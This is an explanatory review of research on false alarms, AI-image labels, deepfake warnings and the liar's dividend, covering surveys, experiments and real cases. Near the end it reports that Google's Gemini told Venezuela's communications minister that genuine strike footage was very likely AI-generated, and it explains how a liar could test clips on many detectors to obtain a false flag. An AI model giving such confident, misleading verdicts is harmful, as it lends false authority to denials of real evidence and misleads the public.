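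However, people's beliefs about how often false alarms happened didn't predict whether they took shelter. When asked how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, 64.8% answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. The actual false alarm ratio didn't predict these answers. Nobody officially tells the public that a warning was false, so residents have to work it out from what they see and hear.

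This makes the finding hard to interpret. People may respond to a poor record without being able to describe it, just as they gradually stop looking up at car alarms. Or the counties may differ in some other way that affects both the forecasts and the response. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, which they believe was the first direct evidence of its kind.

In a larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four surveys with more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. Respondents also overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and the actual false alarm ratio again didn't predict their estimates. Unlike in the earlier study, the ratio didn't predict protective action either. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act.

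But a difference would have been hard to detect in this sample. On average, about 87% of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. If a cry-wolf effect sets in at a much lower rate of false warnings, it would already have affected most of the sample.

Opinion surveys support the effect indirectly. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who believed their warning system gave false alarms or missed events trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. They also found that perceptions of accuracy depended partly on the system's actual record, but Trainor and colleagues and Lim and colleagues did not find this link.

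An experiment can control the false-alarm rate, whereas surveys can't assign people to counties at random. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. They faced a heavy penalty if untreated roads froze. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly had no significant effect on compliance with the advice. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved compliance.

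Very low false-alarm rates can lead to poor decisions because warning only when a threat is nearly certain leaves people unprotected. Suppose salting the roads costs $1,000 and an untreated freeze costs $6,000. Salting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze is above one in six, so a good adviser will often recommend it on nights when the roads don't freeze. A tornado warning that is right a quarter of the time is worth obeying for the same reason, since an hour in the cellar is a minor inconvenience compared with being caught outside. People who keep sheltering despite many false alarms may be making a sound choice, so this doesn't show that they trust the forecast.

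A viewer deciding whether to believe a labelled photograph has less at stake. If she wrongly doubts a stranger's genuine picture, she loses almost nothing, because the harm falls on the photographer. She therefore has little reason to check a poor label or to stop following it. Here, research on warnings may be more useful for explaining why people tolerate bad labels than for predicting when they will stop following them.

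### Which mistakes cost a system its trust?

Some research on advice from computers seems to contradict the survey. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and often avoided the algorithm even when they had seen it do better. Other experiments have found the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in which people give a computer's advice more weight than a person's.

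Dietvorst and colleagues let participants see the outcomes, which explains part of the difference. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters over repeated use. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The researchers chose difficult questions; in a trial run with two possible answers to each, students were right 47% of the time, no better than guessing.

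The assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the fifth tested how much influence it still had. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the assistant's influence. The wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.

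Participants also relied heavily on all the assistants from the start, rather than gradually coming to rely on the good ones, and did so until they saw evidence of a mistake. If people approach labels in the same way, they will trust a new labelling system before they have evidence that it is accurate, and will keep trusting it until someone shows them its errors.

An assistant that argues its case is more persuasive than a two-word label, so the percentages don't apply to labels. But one of the experiments also tested a bare statement of the answer, which is closer to a label, and a good track record increased the influence of the statement and the conversation by similar amounts. The comparison with pictures is also reasonable because people who can barely tell AI images from photographs, like students who can barely answer the questions, can't judge an adviser by checking its advice.

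Telling people the right answers doesn't fully correct their judgements. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), participants judged whether videos were deepfakes, received the right answers, and later judged the same videos again. They reversed more than a quarter of their judgements on one collection of videos and about a third on another. More of these changes were corrections than new errors, but about a fifth of the judgements were wrong both times. If people forget or misremember which videos were fake, they will probably also forget which labels were wrong.

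Feedback on labels is rare, and some people get more of it than others. Suppose a viewer sees 100 labels, 20 of them wrong, and recognises one in ten of the wrong ones. She notices two mistakes and, if she assumes the rest are right, concludes that the system is 98% accurate when the true figure is 80%. A photographer who finds the label on five of his own genuine pictures sees five mistakes out of five. Both are reasoning correctly from what they have seen, but they reach different conclusions about the label. This could be why photographers have complained about Instagram's tag while the experiments have shown no sign that ordinary viewers ignore it.

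How obvious a mistake is also affects trust. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites research by Raux and Dreyfuss, who found that people lower their estimate of a system's accuracy more when it fails at an easy task than at a hard one. A few of the focus group participants similarly said they would lose trust sooner if "obvious" AI images went unlabelled. Judging a detector this way can be misleading, because a task that is easy for a person may be hard for a detector. For example, a watermark check will miss even an obviously fake image if the generator embeds no watermark, and people can't infer from that miss how often the check flags real photographs.

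One noticed mistake doesn't usually destroy trust. After an earthquake near Marmara Ereğlisi in Turkey in 2025, Google's Android system sent alerts to phones, but some recipients felt no shaking, so the alert seemed false to them. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) reports that 398 of these people, more than expected, said they would trust the alerts less, but 1,022 said the experience made no difference. Alerts that arrived after the shaking did more harm to trust, since their recipients knew for certain that the system had failed them.

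Repeated false alarms can make people less willing to rely on a warning. In the American town of Carnation, an evacuation siren has sounded falsely so often that residents now hesitate when they hear it. Becker, a resident, told Nautilus that if it sounded she would probably feel a rush of panic but wait to find out whether it was real, though she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision. The siren's errors were loud, repeated and obvious to everyone who heard them, none of which was true in the survey of AI labels.

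People also judge whether a mistake was reasonable. Trainor and colleagues found that four-fifths of the people they surveyed understood a false alarm as a predicted event that didn't happen, and more than three-quarters of those volunteered an opinion on whether the warning had been justified. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a study of volcano warnings, cites La Soufrière in the Caribbean, where the authorities evacuated people in 1976 and no major eruption followed. Later assessments judged the evacuation justified. The study argues that compliance falls most when people treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about false alarms, because this can limit scepticism.

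A photographer whose picture is wrongly labelled seldom gets an explanation for the mistake. People can understand a warning about a volcano that then stays quiet, because the volcano was still dangerous. But when a detector flags an untouched photograph, viewers see only a label that says "AI", without the evidence or margin of doubt that might have made the mistake look reasonable.

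## Do warnings about fakes make people doubt genuine material in general?

A label applies to one item, but people also get general warnings about fakes from news reports on deepfakes, platforms' tips for spotting false stories and fact-checks of claims they have never seen. These warnings may cause general scepticism, meaning lower belief in all items, true and false. In the terms of the label survey, people's bias towards disbelief would rise while their d′, their ability to tell true from false, stayed the same.

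### Warnings about false news

In April 2017 Facebook put tips for spotting false news at the top of users' feeds. A month later, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, tested a similar message on about 2,560 Americans from Mechanical Turk. Participants read either the warning or neutral instructions, then rated the accuracy of nine political headlines, six false and three true, on a scale from 1 to 4.

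The warning lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 of a point and ratings of true ones by 0.12, a difference that could be due to chance. It made people slightly more doubtful of both kinds of headline, but no better at telling them apart.

Clayton and colleagues also showed some participants fact-checkers' tags on four of the six false headlines. The tag "Disputed" lowered belief in a headline by 0.24 and "Rated false" lowered it by 0.34, three to four times as much as the general warning. Neither tag measurably lowered belief in the true headlines.

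*Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (2023) describes an experiment closer to ordinary news reading, because every headline was true. In January 2022, 1,305 Americans each read one article. Some read a warning that misinformation is everywhere, and others read a reassurance that it is relatively rare. Others read a false article, which either denied that humans cause climate change or claimed that a corrupt elite controls the media, and some of them then saw a fact-check of it. A control group read about the restoration of a painting. Everyone then rated the credibility of four headlines from 0 to 100.

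People who had read the warning found the true headlines less credible than the control group did. With about 260 people in each group, a difference had to be at least roughly four points to stand out from chance, so the loss was probably at least that large. The fact-check had no significant effect, though the experiment could easily have missed a loss of two or three points. The false article also made the true headlines seem less credible, mainly on climate change, where it contradicted the headlines that followed. That looks more like ordinary persuasion than a general loss of faith in news.

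The researchers began from truth-default theory, which holds that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. A warning about misinformation may make at least some readers suspicious. *Striking the balance between fake and real* reports that similar warnings had no overall effect on people's ability to tell true from false, and that how much the warnings reduced belief in accurate information depended on people's existing trust in the media.

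### Warnings about deepfakes

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) put directly above political videos a warning that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said. The warning did not refer to the video below it.

In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. The warning made people more inclined to call the video fake, by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale for the real recording and 0.50 for the deepfake, but the difference between these effects was not significant. Participants couldn't tell the two versions apart with or without the warning.

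The second experiment used a real clip from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Ternovski and colleagues picked it because the position is unusual for a Republican. Among 1,925 people who knew Romney's party, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. The average rise was 0.26 points, about a third of the effect on the actor's real video.

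The warning also changed what people believed about Romney. The share who said he had ever supported access to abortion fell by 14.1 percentage points, or by 3.1 points when participants had to name facts about him unprompted. Both falls were statistically significant. Labels barely changed opinions in the experiments on the Green Deal and student-athletes, but those items were mostly arguments. The Romney clip was evidence of what he had once said, so doubting the clip led people to doubt that he had ever supported access to abortion.

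The placement of the warning probably made the effect larger. A viewer who sees a notice about deepfakes above a particular clip may reasonably conclude that somebody suspects that clip. People usually hear about deepfakes from the news instead, long before they see a video they might doubt, but they may hear about them often. In March 2021, Ternovski and colleagues searched five popular American news sites and found 11,700 articles mentioning deepfakes, 62.5% of which used words such as "threat" or "danger".

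A single obvious fake can also make people suspicious. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, showed 200 people ten political speeches, some real and some fabricated, and asked only what came to mind. Some participants first watched a video in which a man's face visibly changes shape, while others watched it at the end. Those who saw it first voiced suspicion about real speeches 6.3 percentage points more often. They also voiced suspicion about fabricated speeches 7.4 points more often, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

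Participants rarely suspected that a video was fake when nobody asked them about authenticity. They suspected about 6% of the real videos with sound, compared with 32% of the deepfakes.

Mistaken suspicion can have serious consequences. Ternovski and colleagues describe a case in which Pennsylvania police accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation in the video. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

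### Fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage

In the autumn of 2022, more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong took part in an experiment that compared three common responses to misinformation. Except for a control group, each participant saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. The researchers wrote a standard version of each and a second version meant to cause less doubt. In the second version, the fact-checks emphasised the claim instead of the person who made it, the tips covered biased news, and the news coverage added that misinformation is not widespread. Participants then rated three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale.

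In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in false claims, by 0.14 to 0.37 of a point. Four of the six reduced belief in true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13. Only the fact-checks made Americans better at telling true claims from false ones. Contrary to the researchers' aim, the tips about biased news lowered belief in true claims by 0.10 and had no clear effect on belief in false ones.

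The results in Poland were worse. Four versions lowered belief in true claims, by 0.13 to 0.16, and the standard news coverage made people less able to tell true from false. In Hong Kong, where the sample was younger, none of the messages had a significant effect. The redesigned versions did no better than the standard ones, but more than a third of participants failed a check of whether they had noticed which kind of message they saw, so the difference may have been too subtle for them to notice.

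Most versions had no effect on trust in journalists, scientists or the government. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. But participants had seen only a single pair of posts, and the experiment didn't test what happens to people who see such posts every day.

### The cost of doubt when most news is true

A warning that makes people doubt both true and false items helps when the item is false and does harm when it is true, so its net effect depends on *p*, the share of items that are false. If the warning lowers belief in each true item by *T* and in each false item by *F*, the total gain exceeds the total loss only if *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*T*, which means *p* must be greater than *T*/(*T* + *F*).

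| Source of doubt | Added doubt about true or genuine items | Added doubt about false or fake items | Break-even share of false items |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning, Clayton and colleagues | 0.12 points | 0.08 points | 60% |
| Deepfake warning above the actor's video, Ternovski and colleagues | 0.73 points | 0.50 points | 59% |
| Obvious deepfake shown first, Groh and colleagues | 6.3% of items | 7.4% of items | 46% |
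| Standard news coverage, United States | 0.13 points | 0.14 points | 47% |
| Coverage adding that misinformation is rare, United States | 0.13 points | 0.27 points | 33% |
| Standard fact-checks, United States | 0.11 points | 0.35 points | 23% |

The figures in the last column are rough because the experiments measured each effect imprecisely, but all are far above the real share of false news. According to research cited in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, misinformation makes up less than 1% of people's news diets.

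Suppose a reader sees 1,000 news items, ten of them false. A warning makes her ten percentage points less likely to believe each false item and one point less likely to believe each true one. She then believes one fewer false item and about ten fewer true ones, even though the warning reduced her belief in each false item ten times as much.

This calculation treats doubting a truth as being as bad as believing a falsehood, which is often wrong. Believing in a fake cancer cure can kill, while doubting a report about a cabinet reshuffle does almost no harm. If 1% of news is false, believing a falsehood would have to do about 30 times as much harm as doubting a truth for the American fact-checks to be worthwhile, and about 150 times as much for the general warning. The ratio is lower where fakes are more common. In the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected with high-risk searches, 11%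 of posts were deepfakes, so the deepfake warning would break even if believing a fake did about 12 times as much harm as doubting a real video.

The calculation probably also overstates the harm done by the fact-checks, because researchers tend to choose true claims that participants could plausibly doubt, such as Romney's promise on abortion. Few people would stop believing a football score because of a warning about deepfakes. If only a tenth of the true items were open to doubt, the fact-checks would be worthwhile as long as believing a falsehood was at least three times as harmful as doubting a truth, which is easy to accept.

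People also seem inclined to doubt news even without a warning. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 303 results from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, but they were better at recognising false news than true news by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.39). Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to raise acceptance of true news than to lower acceptance of false news. In a simulation by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, described in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, small increases in the acceptance of reliable news likewise improved people's information more than cuts in the acceptance of misinformation.

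The finding may not apply to everyday reading. The false news in these experiments had already failed a fact-check, and Pfänder and Altay caution that people who can spot false news when asked may not use that ability elsewhere. Asking people to judge accuracy, as the studies in the meta-analysis did, may itself make them suspicious. Participants in Groh and colleagues' open-ended experiment were not asked to do this, and they seldom doubted real videos.

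### When people take a real photograph for AI

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (*AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, 2025) found much more suspicion when they asked about it directly. They gave 2,870 British adults the same article about protests in California from the news site The Conversation. Some saw it with the original news agency photograph and others with a closely matched AI image. Half of each group also saw a line under the picture that credited the photographer or disclosed the use of AI. Participants could then ask for the site's newsletter, and afterwards they said whether they thought the image was AI-generated and rated the site.

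Among people who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% called it AI-generated. Adding the photographer's credit lowered the figure only to 42.9%. Among people who saw the AI image without a label, 45.8% called it AI-generated, so participants could not tell the two apart. They could only answer yes or no, so many of these answers were probably guesses.

Changing the image or the line under it had no significant effect on newsletter requests, which ranged from 36.5% to 39.3%. However, people who thought the image was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and they rated the site's quality lower by a similar amount. This was true even when the photograph was real.

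Adena and colleagues randomly assigned the pictures but couldn't randomly assign what participants believed about them. A reader who already distrusts the press may be quicker to call a photograph fake and also less likely to want a newsletter. Some participants may also have chosen an answer about the image to fit the decision they had just made. The ten-point gap therefore shows that people who suspect a real photograph tend to have a lower opinion of its publisher, but not that the suspicion causes the low opinion. If it did, and 47% of readers suspected every real photograph, the mistake would reduce demand for the publisher's newsletter by nearly five points.

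The researchers also tried to isolate the causal effect of believing that an image is AI-generated. The label raised the share of people who called the AI image AI-generated by about six points, to 51.6%, while the credit lowered the share who called the real photograph AI-generated by about four. Using only this ten-point difference, which came from random assignment, they estimated that believing an image is AI-generated lowers opinions of the site. The estimate for newsletter requests was also negative but too imprecise to be useful. This method assumes that the label and the credit affect opinions only by changing beliefs about the image, but at least one participant took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article. The estimates also combine people who recognised an AI image because of the label with people who trusted a real one because of the credit, so they are only partly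 about real photographs mistaken for fakes.

### How widespread is the doubt?

People can worry about fakes without doubting what they see. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a June 2024 survey of 1,403 British adults. Although 92.1% were concerned that deepfakes would cause general distrust in information, 65.1% somewhat trusted and 4.8% very much trusted that online images, video and audio were genuine. The other 30.1% had little or no trust.

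Sippy and colleagues suggest that people think differently about trust when they consider society instead of themselves. They ran the survey only once, so it can't show whether trust had been falling. Participants had also seen few of the fakes they feared. On average, 9.1% recalled seeing a given political deepfake that had circulated in Britain, but 3.5% also recalled one that the researchers had invented, so true exposure was below 6%.

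Seeing many fakes doesn't seem to make people more doubtful if they don't recognise them as fake. In another experiment, Groh and colleagues showed 1,006 people 20 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, either four or 16 of them fake. Participants did not know how many were fake and got no feedback. The share of fakes barely affected their overall accuracy. Those who saw more fakes were less likely to call a speech fake, which made them 7.2 points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fake ones.

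Groh and colleagues think that people may not expect so many fakes. Participants may also have judged the speeches against each other. Someone who assumes that about half the speeches are fake, and sees 16 fakes out of 20, will mistake some of the fakes for real speeches and find the four real ones convincing by comparison.

Studies of labels also provide evidence against a general effect. In Altay and Gilardi's study, AI labels did not change trust in news or journalists, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues found about the same bias towards disbelief with and without labels in their survey. Concern about fakes may even help trusted publishers, since readers who are unsure what to believe may value a source they know. Adena and colleagues cite a field experiment by Campante and colleagues in which drawing attention to AI-generated misinformation increased engagement with a news outlet.

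### Warnings about one item and warnings about everything

Trust in unlabelled items can rise after labels and fall after general warnings. Tags on some headlines give people slightly more reason to believe the untagged ones (the implied truth effect). A general warning doesn't identify which items are fake, so people can learn from it only that fakes are more common than they thought, which is a reason to doubt every item.

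Suppose a reader thinks that 30% of items are fake, and a general warning raises her estimate to 40%. She now trusts every item ten percentage points less. If the platform also labels half of the fakes and 5% of the genuine items, and she knows this, then by the earlier formula she will give an unlabelled item a 26% chance of being fake. She trusts it slightly more than she did before the warning.

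Clayton and colleagues similarly found that the general warning lowered belief in true headlines by 0.12 when participants saw no tags, but made almost no difference (a rise of 0.02) when they also saw "Rated false" tags. The evidence that the tags changed the warning's effect is modest, because the statistical result was only moderately clear and the researchers had not predicted it.

Fact-checks can help readers tell true claims from false ones, or they can make readers doubt true claims as well. A tag on a headline in the feed helps readers sort the items in front of them. The mock fact-checks in the United States and Poland concerned other claims, so they reminded readers that falsehoods circulate but didn't help them judge the true claims they later rated. This may be why the mock fact-checks lowered belief in some true claims, while Clayton and colleagues' tags did not.

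Even when each video is accurately labelled, people may later doubt the real ones. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024), 204 people watched real and deepfake videos of President Biden, all correctly labelled. They later recalled 93.8% of the deepfakes correctly but only 84.2% of the real videos. They misremembered real videos as deepfakes about two and a half times as often as they misremembered deepfakes as real.

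Faulty detectors could also add to general scepticism by making fakes seem more common than they are. Suppose that 0.2% of items are fake and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. It will flag about 5.2% of all items, so a viewer who believes every flag will think fakes are about 26 times as common as they are. None of these experiments tested whether mistaken labels make people overestimate how common fakes are.

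## Can people dismiss genuine evidence as fake, and do faulty detectors help them?

Once the public knows that software can fake a convincing video, a person caught on a real one can call it a deepfake, and part of the audience will believe the denial or at least become less sure. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, named this benefit the liar's dividend. They argued that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so well-meant warnings also help liars.

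Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a damaging clip is fake. She also assumes that politicians always deny fake clips and deny genuine ones half the time. A denial then doubles the odds that the clip is fake, from 1:9 to 2:9, and her confidence that it is genuine falls from 90% to 82%. If warnings about deepfakes had already raised her initial doubt to 20%, the same denial would lower her confidence from 80% to 67%, so a lying politician would reduce it by 13 points instead of 8.

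If every guilty politician issued the same denial, it would carry no information and a careful viewer would ignore it. The tactic should therefore work less well as it becomes routine, but only if viewers learn how often such denials are lies.

### Denying a scandal that really happened

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, describe two ways a politician could benefit from falsely calling real evidence fake. The first is to create uncertainty by suggesting that nobody can tell what is real. Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, did this in 2017 when he answered questions about police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photographs dating back to 2012. The fake pictures did not discredit the others, but they gave people a reason to suspend judgement. The second is to rally supporters by blaming opponents. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said that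 his enemies had released "phony" tapes of him insulting women and Black people, although experts had confirmed that the recordings were authentic.

Schiff and colleagues tested both strategies in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some participants then saw a statement in which the politician called the report false or the video a deepfake. The researchers wrote these statements, modelling them on what other politicians had said. A comparison group saw no response. Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

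Two of the experiments used both text and video. The table gives the change in support compared with saying nothing, in standard deviations.

| Evidence of the scandal | Denial that creates uncertainty | Denial that blames opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | no significant change | no significant change |
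| Video, November 2022 | no significant change | +0.14 |

False denials of written reports almost always raised support for the politician. In the February 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read only the report said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. The denials persuaded people of all parties. Blaming opponents worked best with members of the politician's own party (0.28), but it also raised support by 0.17 among members of the other party, whom the researchers had expected to punish the politician for blaming opponents.

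Video was much harder to deny. Three of the four tests found no significant gain from denying it, and the one exception came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been high. Participants were also more familiar with deepfakes in the second experiment, where 8% had never heard of them, compared with 22% in the first. The samples came from different survey companies, though, which could explain the change.

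The comparison between text and video is not quite fair, because the politician only had to call a written report untrue but had to claim that a video was a deepfake, which is a more specific and less likely explanation.

People can also support a politician without believing the denial. In three experiments, the denials had no significant effect on belief in the scandal. In the last experiment, the researchers asked a more precise question, whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Of the people who saw no denial, 44% believed he or she had, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw one. Part of the dividend may therefore come from something other than doubt, such as admiration for a politician who fights back.

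None of the four experiments that compared denial with silence found a loss of trust in the media. Most experiments on AI labels and fact-checks likewise found no change in trust in institutions. Trust in the media may also have been too low to fall much, because only 23% to 33% of the people who saw no denial said they trusted the media. Each participant saw at most two scandals, so the experiments can't show what years of such denials would do.

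A politician who has been caught could also apologise or simply deny the story without mentioning misinformation. In an experiment that compared these options after a written report, claiming misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology and 0.06 more than a plain denial, though the second difference could be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that claiming misinformation works better than a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues point out that a plain denial might work better than it once did because people now have fakes in mind, but nobody ran the same experiment before deepfakes existed.

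Fact-checks may reduce the support a politician gains from a denial. In the spring 2021 experiment, the denial alone raised support by 0.08, a gain of borderline statistical significance. Among participants who also read a fact-check rejecting the denial, the gain was almost zero. Because the original gain was so small, this isn't strong evidence that fact-checks would cancel the larger gains in the other experiments.

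The liar's dividend could be smaller in practice than these figures, because participants read the scandal and the denial within moments of each other, whereas real denials often arrive after people have formed opinions. It could also be larger, because these politicians had left office and the scandals were old. A sitting leader with loyal media could repeat a denial for weeks.

### Has video become easier to deny?

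In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel doubted that real video was as hard to dismiss as those results implied. Image and video generators had improved a great deal since 2022, and half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to disbelieve. The researchers therefore showed a German audience footage of two American state politicians whom few Germans would know.

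The experiment took place online in early 2024. It used genuine clips of Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, and Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut, slurring their words during speeches. Participants imagined finding one of the clips on social media with an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented response, either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake, and rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7.

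| Response | Leadership, Phelan | Leadership, Comey | Belief that the video was manipulated, Phelan | Belief that the video was manipulated, Comey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 2.97 | 3.01 | 4.09 | 3.32 |
| Deepfake claim | 4.39 | 4.07 | 5.21 | 4.12 |

The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by about 1.2 points, roughly one standard deviation. This was about ten times the advantage that claiming misinformation had over apologising in the American experiment with written reports, although the two teams measured different things. The claim also made people more inclined to think the clip was manipulated. Even viewers who had just read Phelan's supposed apology were on average unsure whether the footage was real (4 on that scale meant "undecided").

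However, the design can't separate the benefit of lying from the harm of apologising. Someone who apologises for being drunk at work confirms the allegation, and observers will rate that person as a worse leader. Grohmann and colleagues had no group that read a plain denial or no response, so the true gain from calling the evidence a deepfake could be much smaller than 1.2 points.

Their own analysis also supports this. They estimated that the belief that the video was fake accounted for 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings, or about a sixth. The rest had some other cause, and the admission of guilt is an obvious candidate. Even the 0.20 is uncertain, because the researchers assigned the responses at random but not the beliefs. Someone who already likes a politician may be quicker to call the clip a fake.

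The sample was also small and unrepresentative. The 182 people left after the researchers removed careless answers had an average age of about 30, and 62.6% were students. They had no political stake in Texas or Connecticut, so they had little reason to defend or distrust the politicians. As in the American experiments, the deepfake claim did not significantly change trust in the media.

The experiment does show that viewers will adopt a false explanation of a genuine video when the person in it offers one. A statement from the accused was enough to increase, by nearly a full point, viewers' belief that the footage was manipulated. The American experiments did not ask about manipulation in this way. The evidence that video holds up against such claims comes from 2021 and 2022, so it may describe only that period.

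People may dismiss real evidence even before a politician denies it. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) asked participants to sort authentic political videos from deepfakes. Participants often mistook an authentic video for a deepfake when it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. The study also found deepfakes about as credible as false stories told in text or audio. The mistakes about real videos are more useful to a lying politician, whose supporters are already inclined to believe a denial. Chesney and Citron predicted in 2019 that knowledge of deepfakes would give people a convenient reason to reject what they didn't want to believe.

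### Does a wrong verdict from a detector strengthen a denial?

None of these experiments gave participants a detector's verdict along with the politician's denial. The claim that faulty detectors help liars is therefore an inference, though some experiments support it indirectly. The fact-check that rejected a politician's denial appeared to cancel the denial's benefit. Hameleers and Marquart's false fact-check lowered the credibility of a genuine video even though the speaker had not denied it. These results suggest that a detector that wrongly flags a real recording would help a politician who falsely denies it.

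Probability gives a further reason to expect this. An accused person's denial is weak evidence because he would probably deny the clip whether it was real or not. A detector's result doesn't depend on his interests. The viewer in the earlier example was 90% confident that a clip was genuine, and 82% confident after the denial. Suppose she then learns that a detector flagged the clip, and she believes that the detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items. The flag multiplies the odds that the clip is fake by 90, from 2:9 to 180:9, and her confidence that it is genuine drops to 5%. If the detector were as weak as the text classifier that OpenAI withdrew in 2023, whose flag multiplied the odds by about three, her confidence would drop only to 60%.

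The better a detector's reputation, the more its rare mistakes help liars. Viewers are also unlikely to catch those mistakes. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people kept relying on labels when a third of the labels were wrong.

A liar who wants to dismiss a genuine clip as fake can test it on several detectors and publish only the result he likes. Suppose ten free detectors each catch 90% of fakes and wrongly flag 10% of genuine clips. If their errors were independent, at least one would flag a genuine clip 65% of the time and a fake clip almost always. A viewer who sees a single flag and doesn't know about the other nine tests would multiply the odds that the clip is fake by nine, when the correct factor is about 1.5. Detectors tend to make the same mistakes, so the true chance of a false flag is lower than 65%, but the liar can get more attempts by cropping and recompressing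 the file.

Detectors may be least accurate on the clips that people most want to deny, because phone footage of violence that has been forwarded many times is often blurred and compressed in ways that trigger false flags.

This assumes the audience would otherwise have believed the clip. A supporter of the accused may dismiss it without a detector's help, and someone who has seen three recordings of the event from different angles should not be swayed much if a detector flags one of them.

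### Cases outside the laboratory

The clearest case of a detector's error helping people deny real evidence dates from October 2023. Days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli prime minister's office published photographs of what it said were babies Hamas had murdered and burned. Social media users ran one of the pictures, which showed a charred body, through a free online detector called AI or Not. The detector labeled it AI-generated, and they circulated a screenshot as proof that the atrocity was invented. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the photograph for the news site 404 Media and found no sign that AI had made it. Others shared a version with a puppy in place of the body and called it the original.

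The people accused of the killings did not have to say anything, because strangers supplied both the denial and the evidence for it. That evidence was the detector's false positive, which became propaganda, a use the tool's makers never intended.

Officials have since used the same argument. In September 2025 the United States government released footage of a strike on a boat that it said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Freddy Ñáñez, the Venezuelan communications minister, suggested that AI had made the video, and quoted an answer he had got from Google's chatbot, Gemini, that this was very likely. Chatbot answers like this are easy to get and read like an expert's findings. Reuters found no evidence of manipulation in its initial checks of the footage.

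In the same week, Donald Trump dismissed a video of someone throwing a bag from an upper window of the White House as probably AI-generated, although his press office had already indicated that it was real, the Associated Press reported. Trump added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

Such denials are older than current AI tools. Schiff and colleagues quote Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, who responded to a report by Amnesty International by saying "You can forge anything these days". They also describe how opponents of Gabon's president alleged that a video in which he appeared healthy was a deepfake. The allegation helped set off a failed military coup. People out of power can therefore use the tactic too.

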